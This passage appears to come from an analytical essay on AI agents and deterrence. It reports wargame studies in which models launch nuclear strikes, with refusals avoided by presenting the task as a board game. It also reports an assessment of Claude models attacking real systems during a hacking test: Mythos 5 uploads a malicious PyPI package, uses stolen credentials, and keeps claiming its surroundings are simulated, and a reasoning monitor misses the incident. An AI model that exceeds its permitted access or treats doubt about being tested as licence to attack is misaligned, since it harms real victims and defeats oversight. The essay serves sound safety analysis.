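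In that version, GPT-5.2 launched in every run with English instructions, and four other models launched in most or all runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. GPT-5.2 had been the most restrained model in Payne's games without deadlines, where its opponent could strike back. The change in its behaviour would make sense if its restraint had depended partly on the risk of retaliation, although Touchent's instructions also stressed winning and gave it no later turn.

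The language of the instructions made a large difference to some models. With Japanese instructions, Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the pointless case fell from 40 per cent to zero, and Gemini Pro 3.1's fell from 53 to 13 per cent. The language in which the model reasoned mattered most. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet English instructions, it launched 37 per cent of the time if told to reason in Japanese and 93 per cent if told to reason in English.

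Touchent suggests that Japanese carries associations with the atomic bombings, although no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The models did mention moral costs and civilian lives, which were not in the instructions. In English, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used such language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. So some models seem to have picked up part of the human aversion from what people have written. But the effect disappears easily. When Claude Sonnet's side was losing and only a launch could save it, it launched 90 per cent of the time even in Japanese.

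Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the task as a board game. Their refusal is evidence of an aversion, but their compliance when he described the task as a game is evidence that a change of description can remove it. An AI agent might keep believing that it was playing a game, whereas a soldier ordered to fire gas shells could not have believed that for long.

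### Agents that think they are in a test

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. To test the models' hacking skills, the company had asked them to find hidden information in a simulated network. It had told them that they had no internet access, but they did because of a mistake in the setup. They were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

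In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

When Anthropic reported three of the incidents in July, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Its later tests cast doubt on this. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and made the signs that the situation was real clearer. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps of the task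 were much more likely to judge the situation real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it carry on.

The other models behaved differently. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, but in most reruns it kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed this was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The victim of such a mistake may still treat the attack as deliberate, as Britain did after the sinking of the *Athenia*.

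An agent that doubts its surroundings are real may be harder to deter. Suppose it values finishing its task whether or not it is in a test, but thinks a reprisal would do real damage only outside one. In the earlier model, a 20 per cent chance of prompt reprisal was enough to deter an agent that stood to lose four times what it would gain. If the agent is 90 per cent sure it is in a test, the loss it expects from a reprisal falls to 0.4 times the gain, and the reprisal must be at least 71 per cent likely to deter it. Mythos 5 reasoned similarly, noting several times that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated.

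Doubt about whether a situation is a test can also have the opposite effect. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's program games, it deters misbehaviour because an agent that misbehaves in a simulation loses the bargain. An agent that expects a test to reward restraint has a reason to hold back whenever it might be in one, but an agent that expects a reward for breaking in can use the same doubt as an excuse. Years of tests that reward successful attacks could therefore teach agents to treat such doubt as permission to attack, even if each test is harmless.

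An AI agent might not believe a rival's real warning, because developers want their tests to look realistic and the agent may have seen many convincing warnings that were only part of a test. Unambiguous evidence did stop Mythos 5, so a rival could try to provide similarly clear evidence that its warnings are real. Overseers can also mistake a real situation for a test. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the surroundings were simulated.

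In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring how they would behave in the real world.

Threatening the principal, in this case the developer, may work better than threatening such an agent. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if it had isolated the tests from the internet, as it intended to. A developer that expected to be held responsible for its agents' attacks, whatever the agents believed, would have a strong reason to check that its tests were isolated.
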